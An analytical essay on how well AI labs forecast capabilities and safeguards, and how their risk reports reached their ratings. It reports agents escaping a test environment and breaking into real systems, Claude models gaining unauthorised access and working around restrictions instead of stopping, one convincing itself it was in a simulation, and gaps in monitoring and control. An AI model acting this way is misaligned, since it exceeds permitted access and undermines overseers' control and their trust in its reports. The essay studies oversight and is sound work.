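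Those percentages overstate the evidence, because the forecasts weren't independent. MATH and MMLU appear in both earlier contests, and one unexpected improvement in models can raise scores on every test. I would treat the twelve as about three or four separate surprises.

The safety list has nothing comparable. Only one of its nine entries was plainly late and two were on time, far too few to estimate a typical delay. Most of the failures are broken or withdrawn promises, so they are better evidence of how far to trust a lab's commitments than of how well its staff estimate work.

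The lists also have different authors. Professional forecasters and outside researchers made most of the capability forecasts that were too slow, while labs made all the safety plans. Lab leaders have tended to expect capabilities slightly before they arrived. If anything, then, they have been somewhat early about both capabilities and safeguards, and the record doesn't show the same people expecting capabilities too late and safeguards too early.

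Steinhardt's contest comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same people forecast everything under the same rules. Alongside the three capability tests, they predicted how well image-recognition systems would resist tiny changes designed to fool them, which is closer to a safety property. They expected a score of 70.4 percent by June 2022, and the actual score was somewhat lower. Capabilities therefore exceeded the forecasts while robustness fell short, which is the pattern people worry about. But this was one robustness test in one year, and the forecasters had considered a score that low reasonably possible.

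### What gets onto a list

Forecasts of AI progress that were too slow are easier to remember than those that were too fast, because a breakthrough makes news when it happens but not when it fails to happen. Suppose half of a hundred predicted developments come earlier than forecast and half come later. If people remember 80 percent of the early ones and 20 percent of the late ones, they will recall 40 forecasts that were too slow and 10 that were too fast, so the forecasters will look much too conservative even though they had no bias. For safety plans, people tend to remember the failures instead, because a broken promise makes news and a safeguard that arrives on schedule usually doesn't.

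Drawing up a list before all the deadlines have passed has the same effect, even for someone with a perfect memory. Imagine ten capabilities that forecasters expect in 2027, with two arriving in each year from 2025 to 2029. The forecasts are right on average, but at the end of 2026 only four capabilities have arrived, all of them early. The Olympiad forecast has this problem, since it predicted the year AI would succeed and could be scored in 2025 only because AI succeeded so soon. Safety plans have the reverse problem. OpenAI could abandon a four-year plan in its first year, but it couldn't have shown that the plan had worked until much later.

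Both distortions produce the pattern the lists seem to show. Forecasting contests that fix their questions and dates in advance avoid most of this distortion, so the test scores deserve more weight than the famous quotations. Nobody seems to have run such a contest on whether labs will finish particular safeguards on time. Sarma and colleagues complain that even for capabilities, there are too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

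The lists also put people who make specific forecasts at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's result didn't surprise him, and he may well have expected it, but a lack of surprise is hard to score. Greenblatt had given a range of numbers, so his forecast could be checked and was listed as a miss.

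## How lab risk reports reached their conclusions

Outsiders can check a risk rating of "very low" by following the reasoning behind it and seeing how its assumptions held up, although they can't score it as they would a forecast of a test result. Anthropic has published enough about its February and August 2026 risk reports, and shown METR enough additional material, to make this possible. The reports have serious weaknesses, most of which look more like weak method than optimism, although the two are hard to tell apart when a method's faults favour the convenient answer.

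### A survey of sixteen people

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Its tests no longer helped much because the model had reached the ceiling on most of them. METR, which reviewed this part of Anthropic's report, says Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 0.1 percent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent.

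If all 16 respondents had put the chance of replacing entry-level researchers within three months at 30 percent, they would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported a unanimous result. But a 30 percent chance is a poor basis for calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

The questionnaire's wording also favored one answer. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the top of the form that their answers would be a main input to ruling ASL-4, a tier of stricter safeguards, in or out. The crucial question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this label could lead people to understate what the model could do.

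Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges but found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

Following up only with people who gave alarming answers can bias a count even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four of 16 people believe a model meets a threshold, 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. Three believers say yes, and three doubters say yes by mistake, so the first count is six, two more than the true number. The lab goes back to those six, and the three doubters correct themselves. The count falls to three, one less than the true number, because the lab never contacts the fourth believer, who said no by mistake.

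Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR said the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50 percent, and one hadn't answered.

The claim grew stronger at each step from the questionnaire to the rating. This matters more than a single miscounted reply, which hardly changes the evidence. The staff had only put the chance below 50 percent. Anthropic wrote in the body of the report that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" full automation of the research. It called the model "far from" full automation in the summary, and it rated the risk as very low.

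The staff may have been too pessimistic about the model's risk rather than too optimistic. METR doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because the programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Employees who make that mistake will overrate the model, which makes a rule-out harder to reach. The survey's design pushed towards a rule-out, the most convenient answer for the company, and nobody knows which effect was larger. The survey was a weak instrument. A team under pressure to clear a model might have designed it that way, but so might a busy team with good reasons to expect a "no".

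### A right answer on inadequate evidence

METR also objected to the argument that Anthropic built on the survey, because a model that can't fully automate research might still speed it up dramatically. Suppose AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. If choosing the direction had taken a tenth of the time and AI did the rest almost instantly, research would go nearly ten times as fast.

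Anthropic had also used AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR an analysis of how staff used the model, results on an index of test scores, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material useful, but not enough without the tests and the record of public use.

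Some of that outside evidence did not exist in February. Anthropic had to make its judgment around the time of release, while METR finished its review in late April, after months of public use without notable incident. Anthropic's conclusion turned out to be right, but that doesn't show its method was sound. Its private material suggests that its real grounds were better than its published ones. The section on automated research took up five pages, compared with 45 for sabotage. Sabotage here means a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

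The sabotage rating is too vague to show whether the risk has grown. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". In February, Anthropic used the same words for Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Better safeguards may have offset the extra capability, but the risk could also have grown several times over and still fit that description.

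### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic runs automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors write and rate conversations for training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

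A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so Anthropic's ordinary reviews couldn't detect the problem. After learning of it, staff had a Claude model search everything people had typed on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors hired to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

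The gap therefore probably did little harm, but it made the February report wrong. Anthropic had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible because of safeguards that included these filters, and it had not considered the contractor platforms. It has since raised its February rating to "low".

This is the same kind of mistake as a reactor study that leaves out the tsunami. An engineer can estimate very accurately how often a filter misses something and still get the risk wrong, because the larger danger is that the filter isn't running. Suppose a working filter lets through 1 dangerous request in 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker has found a place where the filter is off, where half of such requests would succeed. The share that gets through is then

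0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006,

which is six times what the filter's own error rate suggests.

An omission like this is a flaw in the method, but it would count as optimism only if Anthropic had reason to expect such gaps and ignored that reason. Large organisations leave things misconfigured, so some allowance for unknown gaps would have been sensible in February. By August the company was making one, writing that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. It also disclosed that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to several models. They had access to one of its most capable models, without the biological filters, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the unauthorised access from an outside tip.

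### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, after its agents had escaped a test environment, OpenAI disclosed break-ins, including one at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Before the incident, OpenAI had not placed any model at its Critical level. The break-in doesn't prove that it should have, because an agent could break into one or two companies and still fall well short of that level.

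The incident counts more heavily against the safeguards, because OpenAI relied on the test environment to contain its agents and it failed. Overrating a safeguard, unlike overrating a model, makes the present risk look too small. But OpenAI's framework sorts models by ability and gives no probability that a test environment will contain them. A company could have run the same test whether it thought the chance of escape was 1 percent or 20 percent. Sam Altman's remark that this was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" suggests that people at OpenAI were surprised, although he may have been reacting to how serious it was.

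Mowshowitz instead concludes that most of the damage was incidental. The agents were trying to get a better score and did harm along the way, including to OpenAI's own training process. A risk assessment focused on whether a model has dangerous goals of its own could miss an incident like this.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching records of its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and on July 30 it reported three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic said the earliest happened in April. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

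The search had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the batch contained a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January 2026. Anthropic did not know about this break-in when it rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in February.

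These incidents do not make the February rating wrong, because the rating was about catastrophe and they fell far short of that. Claude's instructions also described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. In one case, though, the newer Mythos 5 worked out that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

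The incidents do weaken one of the rating's assumptions, that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. Mowshowitz asks how the company can be sure it would notice, given that it found these cases only after another lab's failure prompted it to look. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude did much of the checking and an earlier automated search had missed one case.

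Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. Boeing also had a warning, a test result that contradicted its assumption about pilots. Anthropic at least published its warnings, but publishing a fault is different from working out what it could do when a safeguard fails on the same day.

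### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering its models as of July 15. The table compares the ratings that changed. In the August report, a section on misalignment replaced the February report's section on sabotage.

| Risk | February rating | August position |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
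| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | February rating corrected to low |

All three changes raised the rating, but only the last was a correction. The other two reflected the greater risk from newer and more capable models, so they don't by themselves suggest that the company had started out too optimistic.

Anthropic based its misalignment rating on a sum. It divided misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would affect a model almost everywhere, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular situations. For each kind,

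risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't stop.

Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the terms, which also depend on each other. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a serious, undetected flaw that shows up almost everywhere. If safeguards stop 90 percent of the resulting harm, the remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent. But such a flaw would have got past the lab's tests, so the safeguards may be poor at catching it too. If they stop only half of the harm, the remaining risk is 1 percent. For this reason, Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's view that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in this case.

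The argument also relies on the claim that current models are bad at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may be better at this than it believes, and concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

Anthropic thought these arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because the recent incidents had made it less certain. This is the clearest case in either report of Anthropic overruling its inside view, and it did so in the cautious direction. Senior people argued on both sides of the decision, according to a review that Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 write with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but said it had lacked the time to address it in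 more detail.

The increase may also understate how much Anthropic's risk assessment changed. In February, the company's definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes, so Anthropic gave a higher rating to a narrower risk.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.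 Examples that the company had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is better evidence of optimism than anything in the February survey, because it concerns how much a lab trusts its own safety work. But it is one group's judgment, from what METR itself called a fairly lightweight review. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the rating was correct for much the same reason METR had accepted the February rating on automated research, which was that the model wasn't able to do the dangerous thing. That will stop being true as models improve, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

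### Just under the threshold

By August, Anthropic had replaced the threshold behind the February survey with the current one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. According to a news story carried by Webull, the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

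Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

If the error in an estimate of 1.97 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic believes its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance but wouldn't make it small enough to ignore. In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, where she reads METR's findings as showing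 that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

That same month, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it tightened security as if the model had. Anthropic thought that crossing its own threshold was plausible, but it reported that its models did not meet it.

Anthropic had an incentive to report a figure below two, because passing that threshold can require it to get an outside review. But it is very unlikely that the company was trying to avoid scrutiny, because it gave METR the private report and a lot of other data, and METR then published its disagreement.

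Ordinary uncertainty explains much of the rest. METR notes that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Kinniment and colleagues describe similar trouble measuring capabilities in METR's own tests. This uncertainty explains why nobody could say whether the figure was above or below two, but not why the public heard only that it was below.

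### How long problems went unnoticed

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more misbehaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam.

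A month earlier, Anthropic had finished searching 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. The two announcements are consistent, because a false tip is less serious than a break-in. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the September result that Claude was otherwise staying within bounds.

None of these events was a catastrophe, so they can't show that Anthropic underestimated catastrophic risk. They are much better evidence of how quickly the company notices problems.

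| Problem | Time before Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|
| Biological filters off for contractors | 11 months |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the three break-ins reported in July | About 3 months |
| False tip to the police | About 2 months, including the time taken to report it |

When Anthropic published its February report, the filters were off and the January break-in had already happened, so there were at least two undiscovered problems. The January and April break-ins were still undiscovered on July 15, when coverage for the August report ended. An assessor who assumed that a couple of unknown failures existed would have been right both times.

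In August, Anthropic based part of that assumption on experience. In February it had less experience to draw on, but it could have used records from other industries. This is the closest either report comes to reference-class neglect. The table includes only problems that someone eventually found, so the true delays may be longer.

### One open lab among several quiet ones

Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because Anthropic published it or let METR see it. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz criticizes much of the August report, but he became moderately more positive about Anthropic after reading it, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad and hadn't expected the company to disclose them all.

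Counting disclosures would be a poor way to compare labs. Suppose two labs have each had 20 incidents. One searches thoroughly, finds 15 and publishes them all. The other checks a fifth of its records, finds four and publishes one. The first lab would look 15 times as dangerous, even though both had the same number of incidents and the first would be in a far better position to fix its problems.

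For Google DeepMind and Meta, the nearest equivalent is METR's pilot assessment of early 2026, which also covered Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the systems that monitor them. The summer's failures are consistent with this conclusion but make it less reassuring. The contractor platforms' filters were off, so no model had to evade them, and Claude's January break-in went unnoticed for months with no sign that Claude had tried to hide it.

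The pilot also can't show whether Google's ratings are more or less optimistic than Anthropic's, because METR published its findings for the industry as a whole. METR says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability. Readers can trace Anthropic's February rating to a question with a badly chosen lowest answer, but nobody outside Google can check the evidence behind a Google DeepMind rating, and that evidence might be much better or much worse.

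Anthropic's record shows that a lab with unusually detailed risk reports can overlook a disabled safeguard for most of a year, and other labs have no obvious protection against the same mistake. OpenAI's escape in July shows that at least one of them had serious failures too. But the four break-ins all came from tests built by a single outside partner, so their number is weak evidence of how often break-ins happen across the industry. The survey's faults were in one questionnaire, and another lab might have given its staff a better one.

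## Which past cases are comparable with a frontier lab

A lab that wants to allow for late safeguards or undiscovered failures has to base the allowance on a set of past cases. Several sets are defensible, and the resulting estimates can differ by a factor of four for a deadline and by a factor of more than a thousand for a catastrophe. An assessor who wants a reassuring or an alarming number can therefore usually find a set that supports it.

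### One case, many classes

An insurer pricing a policy for a young driver might find that 5 percent of drivers in her city crashed last year, as did 9 percent of drivers her age and 3 percent of drivers with her model of car. All three figures are correct, but nothing in the data shows which one is her risk. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Hans Reichenbach, who thought that probabilities were frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the driver, that might be people of her age, in her city, with her car. But the narrower the class, the fewer cases it contains. If the insurer has covered only 12 such people and one crashed, the 8 percent crash rate is mostly chance. And if the records cover age and car separately, the advice doesn't help, because neither class contains the other.

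Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other accounts of probability besides Reichenbach's, at least those informative enough to guide decisions. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as relative to a description. On this view, the driver has a 9 percent chance of a crash given her age and a 3 percent chance given her car, and there is no further fact about her "real" chance. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but Hájek concedes that the insurer still has to decide which description to act on.

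*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem across a large set of predictions, though they can't solve it for any single prediction. For example, an insurer with a million policies can find out which way of grouping drivers best predicts claims. A lab that kept good records could do something similar with its small deadlines, but not with catastrophes, because there are too few of them.

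### What each class implies

Five classes come up often enough, or fit well enough, to be worth comparing.

| Class | Lab judgment | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| IT projects | Readiness | Typically about a quarter late, sometimes much worse |
| Research programmes | Readiness | Later the less mature the technology, and some never finish |
| Earlier AI forecasts | Arrival | Sooner than most outsiders expect, slightly later than lab leaders expect |
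| Hazardous industries | Present harm | Many small failures, few disasters, and very low risk estimates that are too low |
| Inventions that people could have feared | Harm from future AI | No extinctions so far, which is compatible with a risk of several percent |

Much safety work is ordinary software, such as filters, logs and access controls, so IT projects are a good comparison for it. Anthropic's leaving filters off for contractors was an ordinary IT failure. The comparison doesn't hold for work where nobody knows what a finished product would look like. A company installing a payroll system can tell whether people are getting paid, but a lab has no comparable way to check whether it can detect every kind of deception in a model.

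That kind of work is closer to research. *Predictability of Costs, Time, and Success* distinguishes generating new ideas, such as the first jet engine, from developing useful equipment, such as a new jet aircraft. It discusses only the development of equipment, which suggests that good statistics on generating new ideas may be hard to find.

Space programmes are partly comparable with a frontier lab. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) reports that the US Government Accountability Office has blamed immature technology for much of the delay in military space systems. *The LUVOIR Mission Concept Study Final Report* (2019), a plan for a space telescope that would take more than 15 years to develop, adds three other causes of delay: early designs without enough detail, late changes to requirements, and unstable funding.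 At least three of these four causes also affect AI safety work. The technology is immature, each new model changes what the safeguards have to do, and OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get the computing power it had been promised. But a lab can repair a filter the day after releasing it, which is hard to do with a telescope in space.

Earlier AI forecasts are the closest comparison for labs' predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, because they concern the same technology and are only a few years old. But the correction they suggest depends on who is forecasting, since professional forecasters' dates in 2021 were too late and Elon Musk's in 2024 were too early. The correction can also change as forecasters learn. By 2025, a group bullish on AI was predicting test scores about right, so applying the 2021 correction would have made its forecasts worse.

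Hazardous industries resemble labs in how they assess danger. Reactor engineers and AI labs both estimate the chance of a rare disaster from the failure rates of several layers of protection, and in both cases one cause can defeat several layers. But OpenAI's agents searched for gaps in their containment in July, which a reactor doesn't do. The AI equivalent of a reactor-year is also unclear. At one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, a lab with ten models would have a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 if the whole lab counts as one reactor, or about 1 in 200 if each model does.

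The last class comes from Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which estimates the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that could plausibly have seemed to threaten extinction. None caused it, but a short run of survivals doesn't show that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff therefore added half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record, a standard starting point when data are scarce. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

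0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

The estimate is 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 4.5 percent, if we count ten kinds of threatening technology. It falls to about 0.5 percent if we count the same history as roughly 90 separate inventions.

AI obviously belongs in this class, but the class provides very little information. Anyone counting extinctions will always find zero, because an extinction would leave nobody to count it. Most of the estimate comes from the imaginary half-extinction, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating the estimate as an upper bound.

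### Whether any class fits an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff collected base rates from other classes too. The table gives the weighted averages for a 50-year period.

| Class | Average |
|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% |
| AI systems to date, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% |
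| Threatening inventions | 3.9% |
| Species wiped out by a newly capable species | 6.7% |

The estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The estimates for how much of humanity's present resources AGI would come to control are higher, from 5 to 60 percent.

Freitas-Groff defends this approach against the complaint that it turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks a class that favours its own conclusion. Freitas-Groff argues that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a given number. For example, someone who puts the risk at several percent is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. Identifying that comparison gives the two sides something specific to argue about.

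It doesn't make the number much firmer, though, because the base rate depends on which species count as relevant newcomers. About half of all species of large animal died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the base rate is 50 percent. If all eight species of great ape count, and only humans caused extinctions, it falls to 6.25 percent. Averaged over all 450 or so species of primate, it is 0.11 percent.

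In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that no usable reference class exists for human extinction from AI. They accept that the difference between this and other events is "a matter of degree, not kind". Past data predict coin tosses very well, car accidents fairly well and political events less well. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much harder to predict than political events, because animal extinctions and past industrial accidents don't help anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

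They accept one kind of extinction estimate, for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones occur. Freitas-Groff tried something similar with AI incidents, but had no more than a few dozen fatal ones to work from. The fitted curves put the chance of AI killing everyone in a single year above the combined chance of all AI companies since 1982 doing so. Freitas-Groff called this a fluke of the fit and urged great scepticism about the result.

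A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem either, because a forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk and still keep an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the perfect forecaster would score better.

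On extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument, because a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 constrains an estimate very little. But if no reference class can support an estimate of 10 percent, none can support a rating of "very low" either, so a lab that gives that rating needs another basis for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also concerns governments, which have to justify costly restrictions to people who disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions, so their objection is weak against using IT projects to estimate when a filter will be ready.

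### Analogies and precedents

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the *AI 2027* scenario, lists things people call by that name, including reference-class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other methods then gain credibility from experimental support for reference classes that doesn't apply to them. For example, a manager who doubles a schedule because "things always take longer" may be right, but is relying on intuition rather than a reference class.

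Kokotajlo would drop the phrase and have people name the method they used. One reviewer of the essay replied that this goes too far, since people misuse plenty of good concepts, and another reader saw a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That difference seems real and worth keeping. But Kokotajlo's narrower advice is very useful for lab estimates, especially the advice to separate reference classes from analogies. A reference class has many cases that closely resemble the new one, while an analogy may have only a few that resemble it loosely. By that standard, late IT projects are a reference class for much safety engineering, and the animals that humans wiped out are an analogy for AI.

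Bent Flyvbjerg would be suspicious of a lab that said past cases offered it only analogies. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues think people mistake the first project of its kind in one place for the first anywhere. California has never built a high-speed railway, for example, but other places have built dozens. Similarly, an Olympic host city could have learned from earlier Games that they always go over budget, even if, as the British Olympic Association argued in 2000, cities differ too much for one host to estimate its costs accurately from another's.

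Their best argument applies even to a project that really has no precedent. Such a project will probably go very wrong because there is no experience to build on. If a lab calls its safety work unprecedented, that is therefore a reason to expect a longer delay than usual, not a reason to ignore delays on other people's projects. Sweden used transport projects in this way, as a minimum, when it estimated the cost of dismantling its reactors.

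The argument works better for schedules than for catastrophes. The supposedly unique projects for which Flyvbjerg's team found precedents were all IT projects, such as bank projects to comply with new regulations. Those precedents are little evidence that a model more capable than its makers has one too. It is also harder to set a minimum for a catastrophe, because it isn't clear which of Freitas-Groff's classes AI must be more dangerous than.

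### A two-year safety project

Take a lab that expects to need 24 months to build a system for catching models that behave deceptively. The first class is public-sector IT. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that the typical project took 24 percent longer than planned, which gives

24 × 1.24 ≈ 30 months.

The second is hydroelectric dams, as a sample of large engineering projects. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, covers the schedules of 249 dams. Half overran their schedules by more than 27 percent, and the worst overran by 402 percent. The third is the curriculum teams that Kahneman's colleague recalled. Kahneman's own team had also expected to need about two years.

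| Class | Typical time for the 24-month project | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Public-sector IT projects | 30 months | 34 months, typical of the 18% that went badly wrong |
| Hydroelectric dams | 30 months | 120 months, the latest of 249 |
| New curricula | 84 to 120 months | Never finished (40%) |

Software and dam projects have almost the same typical delay, so choosing between them matters less than choosing between two sets of IT figures. *Double Whammy* (2013) reports a 55 percent delay for ordinary IT projects and nearly 70 percent for the worst sixth. At those rates, a project planned for 24 months would take about 37 or 41 months.

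Those differences are small compared with the gap between building something and working out what to build. If the lab's project is mainly engineering, it will probably be about six months to a year late, but if it is more like the curriculum, it could take most of a decade or fail. The evidence for the third class is only one expert's memory, but it is enough to show that the lab should be asking which of these kinds of project it has, rather than whether software is more like a dam or a railway.

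### Combining classes

Averaging the two durations would be a mistake because the result fits neither class of project. The midpoint between 30 months and the eight years that Kahneman's team took is 63 months, which is much longer than a typical engineering project takes and years shorter than a typical curriculum project takes.

It is better to average probabilities. Say the lab thinks its project is equally likely to be engineering or research, and that 80 percent of engineering projects like this one finish within three years but none of the research projects do. The chance of finishing within three years is then

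0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40 percent.

A lab can also use this approach to update its estimate after a delay. If three years pass and the system isn't ready, the chance that the project was research all along rises from 50 percent to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 percent. The lab should then expect several more years of work, even if the team thinks it is nearly done.

The lab can often get a better estimate by splitting the project up, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend when no past project is a good match for the whole. If 16 of the 24 months are for software and 8 are for finding a detection method that works, the software might take 20 months (16 × 1.24) and the research 32 (8 × 4, the ratio for Kahneman's team). They would take 52 months if done one after the other. There would still be a serious chance that the research never succeeds, which adding a percentage to the schedule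 can't represent.

For catastrophes, the method of averaging can matter more than the choice of reference classes. Freitas-Groff's overall 50-year estimate is 3.75 percent with an ordinary weighted average and 0.03 percent with a geometric one, which multiplies the odds and takes a root. If one class gives 10 percent and another gives 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average is 5 percent and the geometric average is about 0.1 percent.

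The ordinary average makes more sense if the doubt is about which class AI belongs to. For example, if a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease that kills 10 percent of people who have it, and otherwise has something harmless, the patient has a 5 percent chance of dying. The geometric average is more natural when several people give rough estimates of the same quantity. One badly chosen class with a high number can determine the ordinary average, so the lab has to justify the weight it gives that class. It should also avoid counting near-duplicates twice, which is why Freitas-Groff gives overlapping estimates less weight. In the safety project, IT and dams should share the weight for engineering.

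### When to extend a trend instead

A forecaster can compare a case with a reference class of finished cases or extend a trend measured within the case itself while it is still going on. Extending a trend is the better method when the measurements go back a long way on the same scale, the causes of the change are likely to continue, and the forecast doesn't reach far beyond the data. Many questions about when AI capabilities will arrive meet these conditions. For example, how quickly models have been improving at writing software is a better guide to how well they will do it next year than how quickly people adopted the telephone.

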